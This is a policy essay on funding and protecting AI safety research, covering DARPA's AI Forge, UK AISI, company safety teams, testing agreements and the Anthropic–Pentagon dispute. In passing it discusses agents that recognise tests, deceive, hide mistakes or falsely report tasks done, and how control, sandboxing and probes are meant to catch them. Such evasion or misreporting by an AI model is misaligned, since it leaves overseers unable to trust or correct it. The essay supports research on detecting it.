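Safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately, and only 9.5% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller examined used terms from both fields. The two groups also distrust each other's priorities. Some ethics researchers think that work on distant catastrophes takes money from people AI already harms, while some engineers find ethics recommendations too vague to build into a system.

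Roytburg and Miller argue that AI safety and ethics researchers should cooperate more closely. They propose shared tests, such as one that measures both whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly. They also suggest that ethics researchers use interpretability to audit models, and that safety researchers learn from ethicists how to involve the people a system affects.

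Joint work could give one piece of research two sets of users. Suppose a team develops a method for identifying what information a model relies on to make a decision. A security agency could use it to look for signs of deception, and a consumer regulator could use it to find out why a bank's model rejects certain borrowers. Joint work would also give the safety program colleagues who notice harms that are already happening.

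However, a joint project can attract the opponents of both subjects. An official might fund it because of either subject, but might also cancel it over an objection to just one. NSF's cancellations in 2025 looked more like the second case. Researchers could lower this risk by sharing tools and data but applying for separate grants. Roytburg and Miller did not study funding, so their results can't show whether joint projects last longer.

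### Paying for a protected core

The main objection to this procedure is that the easiest mix to fund may leave out the question the program exists to answer. Suppose the manager in the example adds loss-of-control studies, with support of 1 under safety, 0.5 under security and 0 under the other two frames. Misuse evaluations have at least as much support under every frame, so a manager who relied only on the scores would never have a reason to give loss of control a post, however dangerous it might be.

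One option is to fund loss-of-control studies separately. The program could reserve two of its ten posts for them, find money for those posts that does not depend on how the current government frames AI safety, and use the procedure to choose the other eight.

UK AISI's Alignment Project is a larger version of this idea. It began as a fund of more than £15 million from governments, companies, venture capital firms and philanthropies, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*. By February 2026 it had chosen its first 60 projects and had £27 million, compared with the £66 million a year that UK AISI itself receives. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the subject as "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", so funders can support it whether they focus on safety or security. But a British government that opposed alignment research could disrupt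 the fund, because UK AISI runs it.

Private money may also be hardest to get when a program most needs it. After the NSF cancellations, the Spencer Foundation, which funds education research, received five times as many proposals, according to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research*. A safety program that approaches foundations only after losing government funding may have to compete with others who have just lost grants.

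The people in the protected core should probably still work alongside the rest of the program. Two researchers with secure salaries can't do much on loss of control if they can't examine the leading models. Companies may be more willing to give access to a team that also runs misuse evaluations. The Mythos 5 investigation began with transcripts from a cyber test. UK AISI's alignment researchers could study those transcripts because they worked at the same institute as the people who ran the test.

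## Presenting interpretability and control research to defense funders

When a government prefers security to safety, the potential funders of a safety research program often work for defense agencies. Researchers who approach these agencies tend to call their work "dual use", but the phrase has two meanings, and a project may fit only one of them.

In defense policy, a technology is dual use if both civilians and armed forces can use it. A satellite navigation receiver, for example, can guide a delivery van or a missile. AI safety researchers often use the term for a project that has a safety benefit and some other benefit, which need not be military. A method for catching models that ignore their instructions could interest both people who worry about loss of control and a bank that wants to buy a chatbot.

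A defense official will check that a project has a military use, but may have no reason to check that it still answers a safety question. Suppose a university proposes to study AI agents that hide their mistakes, and the agency asks it to study drones that misreport their fuel levels. The work is still dual use in the defense sense, because delivery companies fly drones too. But if a faulty sensor causes the misreporting, the researchers will learn nothing about AI agents that hide their mistakes.

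### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025, opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI (CNAS, *Noteworthy*, 2025). But its case for interpretability research begins with an argument that safety researchers had long made, that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, the White House was concerned about using unpredictable systems for high-stakes national security work, so it wanted the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness with the US center and NSF.

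The plan recommended this program but did not order it, as Breaking Defense pointed out. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a January briefing for members of Congress, described interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, control as ensuring that they remain under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries "such as China". Only robustness is described in terms of adversaries, so interpretability and control should be easier to justify to a later government that worries less about China.

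The White House did not favor every subject that safety and ethics researchers study. In the same plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks.

Outside experts disagreed about the value of the call for research. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at IAPS, a think tank that works on AI security, welcomed it and hoped the program would cover subjects that companies neglect, such as interactions between AI agents. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* argued that many of the plan's provisions reflected emerging bipartisan agreement, which would make the research more likely to outlast the administration. Raj Korpan was more pessimistic in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, because the plan relied on NSF for interpretable AI research while the administration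 was "gutting" the agency.

DARPA was already interested in robustness. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) requested proposals on protecting battlefield AI in March 2025, four months before the plan. The plan probably made more difference to interpretability and control, whose connection to the battlefield is less obvious.

DARPA and NSF announced the resulting program, AI Forge, in June 2026. DARPA runs it from its Information Processing Techniques Office, which shares its name with the office that funded computing research at the time of the Mansfield Amendment. The topics came largely from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no universities, although universities will do the research.

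### What the AI Forge report asks for

The program's main document, DARPA's *AI Forge*, sets out 15 research challenges, five each for interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA said it would update them every six months.

The interpretability challenges include finding the internal causes of a model's behavior, tracing failures that develop over many steps, and automating explanations. The control challenges are getting models to ask for help when they are unsure, recording where each part of an AI system came from, sandboxing agents (confining them to a limited environment), correcting agents while they run, and predicting from tests how they will perform in use. The robustness challenges are mostly about attacks, for example through poisoned training data or one compromised agent in a group.

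Much of this vocabulary comes from AI safety. DARPA wants to test agents for "deception and goal drift", and it warns that agents may do well on tests because they have learned to recognize them. It also attributes some failures to "internal misalignment", meaning that an agent has learned goals that differ from its operator's intentions. The US center helped DARPA and NSF choose these challenges. The center's own list of tasks does not mention loss of control, so working with a defense agency apparently gave it another way to support research on the subject.

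The same term can mean different things to DARPA and to safety researchers. DARPA describes goal misgeneralization as a learned capability that works in training but fails catastrophically in a new situation. Safety researchers usually mean that the model remains capable in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The dental assistant that learned to keep the calendar full would still book appointments skillfully at a practice that needs open slots for its many emergencies. A study of models that become incompetent in new situations would fit DARPA's description but would not address models that competently pursue the wrong goal.

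DARPA also defines control more broadly than most safety researchers do, as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which would include much of alignment research. Control in the narrower sense assumes that the system may not share its operators' aims, and only the sandboxing challenge states this assumption outright. The challenge on records of origin is closer to software supply-chain security. A manager seeking funding for control research should therefore read the individual challenges rather than rely on the heading.

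The table below pairs safety questions with the wording DARPA uses for them. The last two columns are judgments about what would happen to a project that followed DARPA's wording closely.

| Safety question | DARPA's wording | What the project keeps | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which internal mechanisms cause a model's behavior? | "accurately predict, explain, and audit model behavior in mission-critical settings" | Tests of cause and effect | Questions that no operator has asked yet |
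| Will a model keep its intended goal when circumstances change? | "goal misgeneralization" | Tests in unfamiliar situations | Models that pursue a wrong goal competently |
| Can people limit an agent whose aims may differ from theirs? | Containment "without degrading mission effectiveness" | The assumption that the agent may be untrustworthy | The option of giving up a lot of performance for safety |
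| Can people correct or stop an agent while it runs? | "immediate course corrections without degrading mission performance" | Research on correcting and pausing agents | Freedom to stop the agent whenever in doubt |
| Do models behave differently when they recognize a test? | Agents that "learn they are in a test environment" | Nearly all of the question | Little, unless only military agents count |
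| Can people check work that they could not do themselves? | AI systems that "surpass human expertise" | Research on checking experts' and AI systems' judgments | Work outside science, such as checking an AI's business advice |
| Is it safe to let a system keep learning while in use? | The "operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" | Defenses against harmful data | The chance to answer no |

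The last row shows the greatest loss. Continual learning lets a system learn from new data while in use, so an attacker could gradually corrupt it. DARPA acknowledges this danger but has already decided the benefits outweigh it. A researcher could use the money to make continual learning safer, but would struggle to justify studying whether armed forces should avoid it.

### Awards, budgets and the second list

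DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information issued June 1, offered universities $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year. DARPA expected to make several awards annually. The first call for proposals, however, capped funding at $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which runs the program's website. Computing costs don't count toward the cap. *Frontier AI for National Security*, a set of slides by the program's manager, Marge (2026), shows AI companies contributing computing power and credits for using their models.

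GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* reported that the first cycle had closed to applications by late August, and listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. DARPA and NSF do not appear to have released a list of awards or a total budget since then. Five projects funded at the limit would cost $7.5 million, compared with the $10 million a year that the Associated Press reported for the US center.

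A one-year award suits a group that already has staff and experiments under way, but it would be a poor way to start a new group. The lead researcher needs to spend only 20% of their time on the project. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so a university with both an interpretability group and a control group would have to choose between them.

The research topics have already changed once. By late October, GovSignals had listed nine challenges in four areas for the second cycle. The new area, assurance, covers verifying AI results and justifying trust in a system for a particular mission. The challenge titles no longer mention training data, continual learning or groups of agents (the subject O'Brien had hoped to see), though some of the broader challenges may still cover them.

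One of the second-cycle challenges is called "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation". In June, an AI scientist that behaved dangerously was only an example in the sandboxing challenge. Safety researchers who worry about AI systems doing AI research without supervision would probably welcome this change. A defense agency's revisions can evidently move a program toward safety questions as well as away from them.

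Even helpful revisions make planning difficult. Two new lists will normally come out during a one-year project, and ten could come out during a five-year doctorate. A manager could reduce the disruption by choosing a research question that fits several challenges and changing only the application. For instance, research on whether a model's explanations are truthful could fit both the June challenge on automated explanations and the later one on establishing the causes of failures.

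### Four questions to ask about a defense proposal

A manager can test a proposed project by asking whether losing the defense justification would change the experiment, the measure of success, the researchers' access to models and data, or their right to publish.

Researchers can write the plan twice, once for DARPA and once for a foundation that refuses to support military work, and then compare the two. For example, they might propose to test whether a model's stated reasons match the internal causes of its decisions. In the defense version, they could explain that an officer who reviews a decision needs to know whether the model's explanation is true, and DARPA warns of explanations that are "fluent but unfaithful". Both descriptions are accurate, and the researchers could run the same experiment with either plan.

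A difference between the two plans shows what the program would have to replace if the funder left and what the funder is already changing. It isn't always a reason to turn down the money.

#### Causal interpretability

Many interpretability methods can show that part of a model is active when the model makes a certain decision, but not that this part causes the decision. In its first challenge, DARPA asks for evidence of causation.

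Suppose a model that orders supplies keeps choosing the same expensive vendor. Researchers notice that one group of internal signals is strong whenever it does so. They predict that weakening those signals will make the model choose cheaper vendors, then test this on 200 orders it has not seen before. If it chooses cheaper vendors in 190 of them, and weakening other signals makes little difference, the researchers have good evidence that the first group of signals was a cause of the expensive choices. If nothing changes, those signals may have accompanied the choices without causing them.

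The experiment would be the same whether a dental practice or an army depot used the model. In both cases, the researchers would measure success mainly by how often they correctly predicted the effect of a change. DARPA would also want to know whether operators can use the method, but the researchers could test that separately.

University teams can do much of this work on models that anyone can download, and would need only another source of computing power if DARPA withdrew its support. Access to the internal workings of a company's private model is less certain, because credits for running a model do not necessarily let researchers look inside it.

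The program's publication terms look favorable so far. The program expects projects to qualify as fundamental research and to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, so another group could keep using the tools. The June request also included a question about whether universities could handle classified work, so some later projects may have tighter rules. Causal interpretability still passes most of the test on the published terms.

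#### Runtime intervention

Runtime intervention means correcting or pausing an agent while it works. DARPA wants this to happen automatically, quickly and "without degrading mission performance". The performance condition can lead to a different conclusion from the same experiment.

In an invented example, an agent carries out 1,000 tasks, and in 20 of them it starts to do something its operator did not intend. The researchers try two settings.

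| Setting | Harmful tasks stopped, of 20 | Harmless tasks interrupted, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 19 | 98 |
| Permissive | 12 | 10 |

A company running the agent on its own network might choose the cautious setting, which would interrupt 10% of harmless tasks but miss only one harmful task. Under DARPA's condition, researchers would probably prefer the permissive setting, which interrupts about 1% of harmless tasks but misses eight harmful ones. If they published only the setting their funder preferred, a civilian reader could get the wrong advice.

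The military preference may sometimes be the safer one, because an air defense system that pauses unnecessarily during an attack could get people killed. But the harm from an interruption depends on the task, so a result from air defense shouldn't set the standard for an agent that books travel.

The researchers can solve much of this problem by agreeing in advance to publish the results for every setting. DARPA could then use the permissive result and a hospital the cautious one. Access to data could be harder to preserve, because a defense agency may provide realistic data that the researchers would lose when the funding ended. They should therefore repeat at least part of the experiment on data they can keep. If the agency won't let them publish the full results or use other data, the project should count as defense work in the program's plans, however relevant it is to safety.

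### Objections to defense framing

#### Weaker risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the level of danger above which people won't use a system. A civilian regulator might reject an AI agent that fails badly once in 1,000 uses, but a military commander may accept it if the alternative is facing an enemy without one. Researchers who adopt the commander's reasoning could make a high failure rate seem normal, and companies might then cite military approval when selling the same model to hospitals.

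The AI Forge report partly supports this objection, especially where DARPA accepts the risks of continual learning in advance. But DARPA also asks researchers to estimate the risk of "rare but catastrophic failures", a more demanding standard than average performance. A security frame doesn't by itself determine how much risk is acceptable, and the officials who approve a system for use will have more influence on that decision. The research program can help by reporting how often a system fails and under what conditions, without declaring it safe enough. It can also ask the funder to state an acceptable failure rate before the experiment begins, so that nobody adjusts the rate to fit the result.

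#### Military deployment

Some researchers do not want their work to help armed forces use AI. They have good reason to think that work for AI Forge would do so, because DARPA wants systems that can operate in life-or-death situations and act faster than traditional human supervision allows.

NSF expects the program's research to speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies, and DARPA argues that better records of a system's origin would allow faster deployment. If they are right, a lack of trustworthy controls is holding back some deployments, and the research would remove that obstacle. This weakens the common reply that armed forces will use AI anyway and had better do so with good controls.

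The reply is still somewhat persuasive where systems are already deployed. Better controls on an existing system could prevent accidents without leading to many new uses. Which effect is larger will vary by project. A manager should let staff refuse military projects without damaging their careers, and should tell recruits about the funder before they join. A program that conceals its defense funding may lose people when a newspaper reports it.

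#### Faster progress in AI

Research that makes agents more reliable also makes them more useful, so it could speed up the development of dangerous abilities. AI Forge's sponsors openly aim to advance AI capabilities. Erwin Gianchandani, who is responsible for the program at NSF, said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". One interpretability challenge includes a suggestion to use interpretability tools to extract new scientific ideas from models.

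The program's small size limits the likely harm. Marge's slides refer to $3 trillion already spent on AI, and a $1.5 million project is tiny in comparison. But a clever method can have effects out of proportion to its cost, and the program requires teams to share their results. Refusing defense money would not remove the concern, because it also applies to safety research that AI companies fund. Managers could prioritize methods that help people detect or limit bad behavior over those that mainly help agents finish more tasks, though many methods will do both.

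#### Academics and foreign partners

Defense funding could drive away researchers who object to military work and exclude others because of their citizenship. Only US universities and military academies can apply to AI Forge, and its project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Someone on an H-1B work visa may serve as a technical lead, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents.

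Existing foreign partnerships may also become risky. In October 2026, the Pentagon warned that universities could lose federal funding if they worked with organizations on a list of foreign institutions of concern (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*). In April, Sternstein described plans to use AI to check researchers' links to China (2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*). Experts warned that unless people made the final decisions, the software could misclassify research partnerships and hide real espionage. A safety team with Chinese co-authors might reasonably decide that a one-year grant isn't worth the trouble.

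Many American universities have been willing to take part so far. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page reports nearly 130 responses to the June request, and the participants include Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. DARPA treats this as proof of urgent national demand, but each response came from a university's administration, so the total doesn't show how many individual researchers want to join. Some universities may also have applied because they had just lost NSF grants.

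Some people in the alignment field have welcomed the program. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, described it as a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use. A research program can reduce the downsides for everyone else by giving its defense project a separate staff and budget from its international work. The open-source requirement also helps, because a British or Japanese group that cannot join could still use the published tools.

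### What to tell a defense funder

DARPA's case for AI Forge depends on the claim that companies will not do this research because it has no immediate commercial payoff. "The market will not solve this organically," according to Marge's slides. This claim is hard to reconcile with the argument that companies should pay for safety research because customers distrust unreliable agents. A manager who makes the first argument to DARPA and the second to companies will eventually have to explain the difference.

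Both claims can be true if they concern different parts of the work. A company has a reason to pay for fewer mistakes in ordinary use. It may have less reason to study a determined enemy who spends months corrupting a system, or an agent that must keep working after losing contact with its operators. The proposal should specify which part DARPA would fund and which already has other funding.

The proposal should also state the safety purpose plainly. An official who knows the researchers study misaligned agents can defend that subject to superiors, and DARPA has already used the word "misalignment" in public. Researchers who hide their purpose could lose the project and the agency's trust if an official discovers it later.

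### How to notice mission drift

A new list of challenges may mean that researchers have learned which questions matter, so it is not mission drift in itself. Drift will usually show in a program's choice of projects before anyone admits it.

Before accepting defense money, the manager could write down the program's original safety questions and ask an outside researcher to check each year how many projects still address them. If eight of ten projects do in the first year and only four do in the third, the program has probably drifted, even if its budget has doubled and every project still has "control" in its title. The researcher should look at the experiments and results, since the titles will tend to follow the funder's latest vocabulary.

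A change in how a team measures success is another warning sign. A team that used to report how many harmful actions it caught might start reporting only how many tasks the agent completed. It may also move its experiments from widely used models to one military system, which would make the results less useful to anyone else. Its papers might still describe methods but leave out the cases where the methods failed.

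The manager should also check which kinds of studies researchers have stopped proposing. Under AI Forge, a researcher can easily justify studying how to make a battlefield agent more trustworthy, but proposing a study that might conclude nobody should use the agent takes more independence. If a program once ran such studies and nobody has suggested one in two years, the staff may have learned not to propose them.

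## Keeping the support of AI companies

A defense agency can pay researchers, but it usually can't give them an unreleased AI model. For that they need the company that built it. Companies can also supply computing power, salaries and data, such as records of what went wrong when customers used an AI agent. A foundation could pay the salaries instead, and a university could rent the computers, but only the companies have the unreleased models and the customer records.

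In return, a company can expect fewer product failures, and evidence that customers and regulators have more reason to trust than the company's own tests. A government program can also give the company a reliable contact among officials, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted the US center to do. Fewer product failures help a company under any government, but evidence for regulators is of little use to a company that expects no regulation.

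### What happened to the companies' own safety teams

An outside program usually depends on a company's own safety researchers to arrange access and explain the models. Those researchers have not always had secure support themselves.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its other members, about 25 people, to different work. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reset computing budgets every quarter, and its managers routinely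 refused the team's requests for extra capacity.

Leike resigned from OpenAI, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said the company needed rigorous testing and a close connection between safety and capabilities. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the missing computing power. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, but one said the team had lacked computing power from the start. If most of them were right, the team's resources depended partly on Sutskever's standing in the company.

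The Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026, is a weaker example despite its name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, OpenAI had described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, and it called the change a routine reorganization. Closing the team therefore probably ended little technical research.

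OpenAI's changes that summer affected more of the technical work. In July it put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), both agreed that senior staff in existing teams now handled biological and cyber risks separately. Constantin argued that no single team could now see all the risks together, while OpenAI said the leaders of this work all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. An outside program should care more about whether anyone combines the results before a release than about whether the Preparedness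 team still exists.

The program may also have to find new contacts. Heidecke, the head of ethics, the chief futurist and a former leader of safety teams all left within about two months, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One of Axios' sources described the wider wave of executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders, but a program whose access depended on someone who left would still have to rebuild that access.

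*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind shifted its interpretability research from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to a "pragmatic" approach, which favors methods that help with a particular task. The change had a scientific reason. Researchers had put great effort into sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's internal activity into understandable concepts, but in several studies these did worse on practical tasks than linear probes, simple detectors trained to recognize one property.

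Seth and Sankarapu suspect that other pressures contributed, including the race to release products and competition between countries. They don't claim to have proved this, and the disappointing results alone could explain the change. But a detector for one property may not help researchers find a hidden goal that nobody has thought to look for.

Anthropic is their counterexample, because it continued its more ambitious interpretability program. In a blind exercise, teams with interpretability tools were much better at uncovering a model's hidden objectives than a team without access to the data. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the tools and how much from the data, but it suggests that a program studying models' internal workings in depth has good reason to work with Anthropic.

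### Voluntary testing agreements

American companies' cooperation with government testers has been voluntary under both Biden and Trump. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave. The promises covered only models more powerful overall than the company's best existing one, so a less powerful model with one new dangerous ability might not have counted. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

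Under Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the US center and follow government guidelines on testing, according to ABC News. Lutnick kept such agreements, perhaps partly because they imposed no regulation for Trump to repeal. But a company can stop cooperating without breaking a law.

By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the center more money and support. The center tests OpenAI's models but has too little money to test many models quickly. Delays can be expensive for a company waiting to release a model, and customers value approval more when it comes from a respected tester. OpenAI might also prefer one federal tester to several state ones, though that is a guess.

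A manager should usually prefer that a company lobby Congress to fund the center rather than pay it directly. If Congress provides the money, the company can't withdraw it after a bad test result. But critics may say that the center works for the industry, especially if only one company lobbies for it. Support from hospitals, banks and other customers would make that accusation less convincing.

### The White House accord

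On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, they voluntarily committed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards, and the White House was considering making these commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

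The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do the following:

- By December 31, 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
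- By January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may start work before the companies have written the standards, and a company could pass an audit against a weak standard. None of the deadlines requires a company to publish the audit or give outside researchers access to its models. ABC News reported that, as of November, the administration had not said how it would check that companies kept their promises.

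The accord could still help a research program. Auditors will need good tests, and few firms probably have much experience auditing a model that detects when it is being tested. A program could publish methods for all the auditors, who would then use its work at six companies without any of those companies paying it to inspect them. But the new internal teams may try to hire its researchers, and a company that already pays an auditor may see less reason to give anyone else access.

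### When the government turns against a partner

Anthropic signed the accord four days after losing a court case against the same government. The case grew out of a $200 million Pentagon contract from July 2025. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Hegseth set a deadline of February 27, 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump then told government agencies to stop using the company's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026).

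On March 3 the Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. Three days later it ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government on one of the laws, finding that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticizing them. On September 25, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that both rulings were in effect that day.

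The appeals court majority accepted that built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The trade association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened the range of activities that could count as a supply-chain risk. A research program therefore can't protect itself just by choosing a partner with secure models, because the partner's contract terms may be enough for it to be treated as a supply-chain risk.

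The restrictions also cover defense contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Suppose a university team of ten researchers, six of them funded by the Pentagon, has built all its tests around Claude. Depending on the terms of their funding, the six might have to switch to another company's model. They could reuse much of their software but would have to get a new access agreement and repeat their experiments. The other four could continue with Claude if the team had kept the two groups' work and accounts separate.

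Despite the label, UK AISI was still testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in July, and the White House accepted the company's signature in September. But the damage extended to a former employee, Collin Burns, who reportedly lost the top job at the US center because he had worked at Anthropic.

A dispute like this also makes it harder to publish research findings without seeming to take sides. If a team reports that Claude resists attacks better than its rivals, officials may think the team is defending Anthropic, while Anthropic may think a team that reports a serious weakness is helping the Pentagon. The team can reduce both suspicions by publishing its test plan before it has results and running the same tests on several companies' models. It should take these steps even when it studies a company that the government likes, because the next government may not like that company.

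### One company or several

Having several partners makes a total loss of access less likely but a partial loss more likely. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of ending its agreement in a given year, and the companies decide independently. With three partners instead of one, a program's chance of losing all its access that year falls from 20% to 0.8%, but its chance of losing at least one partner rises from 20% to about 49%. The true chance of losing all access is probably higher than 0.8%, because one law or scandal could make all three companies withdraw.

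Each partner also takes staff time. If an agreement needs half a post for legal work, security and technical support, three agreements take up 1.5 of a program's ten posts. A company may offer less to a program that also works with its competitors. One compromise is to get deep access from one company and basic access from two others, and to repeat each important experiment on a model that anyone can download. The program would then keep its methods, and some of its results, if all three companies withdrew.

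### Putting access in writing

OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" shows how little a public promise may guarantee. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Because the promise covered only computing power already secured, the team's share would also shrink as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and doubled its total every year, 5% of the original amount would be 5 units a year, which is only 0.6% of the 800 units it would have in the fourth year. A written agreement should therefore give the amount in processor hours, with a date and the name of someone who can approve more.

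"Access to the model" is just as vague. Seth and Sankarapu use a scale on which testers at the lowest level see only what a model does. Higher levels add company documents, then some or all of the model's internal workings. The level of access can make a large difference. In one set of experiments, linear probes, which need access to the model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The paper proposes adding such probes to existing voluntary agreements, along with experiments that change internal signals and comparisons of a model before and after training.

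The agreement should also specify how many days before a model's release researchers can start testing it, whether they get a version with its safety filters off, and whether they can study models that the company uses only internally. Six months' notice would let them finish experiments if the company withdraws. But lawyers may take months to agree on these terms, and a company may promise less in writing than its researchers would have provided informally. Informal help is still worth accepting, but a program shouldn't hire people on the assumption that it will continue.

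### Useful results and unwelcome ones

A company is more likely to keep supporting research that its product teams use. A program studying whether agents hide their mistakes could, within a week, send the product team every case in which an agent claimed to have finished a task but had not. The team could fix those failures while the researchers kept studying why they happened.

Product teams may ask a safety program for more tests and fewer studies. A manager could limit this testing to a fixed share of staff time, perhaps 20%, and charge for anything beyond it. The limit may annoy the company, but without one the program could become a cheap testing department that postpones its research until after the next release.

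The program also needs a written right to report findings the company dislikes. The company could have 30 days to correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker, but no power to change the conclusions. The agreement should specify who inside the company receives serious findings. The board committees that the accord calls for would be a good choice, because their members are less likely to be responsible for the product's release date. Some companies will refuse these terms or offer only basic access in return. Either outcome is probably better than deep access with a company veto for a program meant to find out whether models are dangerous.

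Researchers hired from AI companies may have agreed not to criticize their former employers. In 2024 Kahn reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign such an agreement or lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. A program should still ask recruits about similar agreements before it assigns them to test a former employer's models.

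### Signs that support is weakening

A company can reduce scrutiny without ending an agreement by providing the model a little later each time or taking longer to approve a report. Each change may have an innocent explanation, so the program needs records that cover several releases to see a pattern.

| Sign | What to record | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Later access | Days of testing before each release | The company now releases models more often |
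| Narrower tests | Planned tests that the company refused or restricted, and why | A test no longer works on newer models |
| Delayed reports | Days the company held each draft, and what it asked to change | The report contains a security flaw that needs fixing |
| Less computing power | Processor hours requested and received | The whole company is short of processors |
| Weaker contacts | Whether the program's contact can still approve requests | The company has reorganized |

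Suppose a company gives the program its models 21 days before one release, 12 days before the next and 3 days before the third. If the program's other partners still allow about three weeks, the company has probably lost interest or has something to hide. If they have all cut the time too, the more likely cause is faster releases or a change in government policy.

The program can discourage companies from providing models late by stating in every report how many days it had, what level of access it received and which tests it could not run. Customers and officials would then know that a good result after three days is weaker evidence than the same result after three weeks, which would give the company a reason to provide the next model earlier.

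## Choosing a legal basis, a host and a mix of funders

An access agreement with a company is of little use if the government closes the program that signed it. How easily a government can close a program depends on how the program began, which institution houses it and who pays its staff.

### Executive decision or statute

A president or minister can start a program by executive decision, often within weeks. The Commerce Department founded the US center that way in November 2023. A later secretary could close it just as quickly, because no law requires the department to have such a center. A program with its own law is harder to abolish, because only Congress can repeal a statute, but it is also harder to create. The House Science Committee approved a bill to establish the center in law in September 2024, and two years later Congress still had not passed one.

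In the United States, even a statute doesn't fund a program, because Congress appropriates money separately each year. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of authorization. Enabling legislation creates a program and sets its rules, while an authorization of appropriations shows Congress's spending committees how much money lawmakers have in mind.

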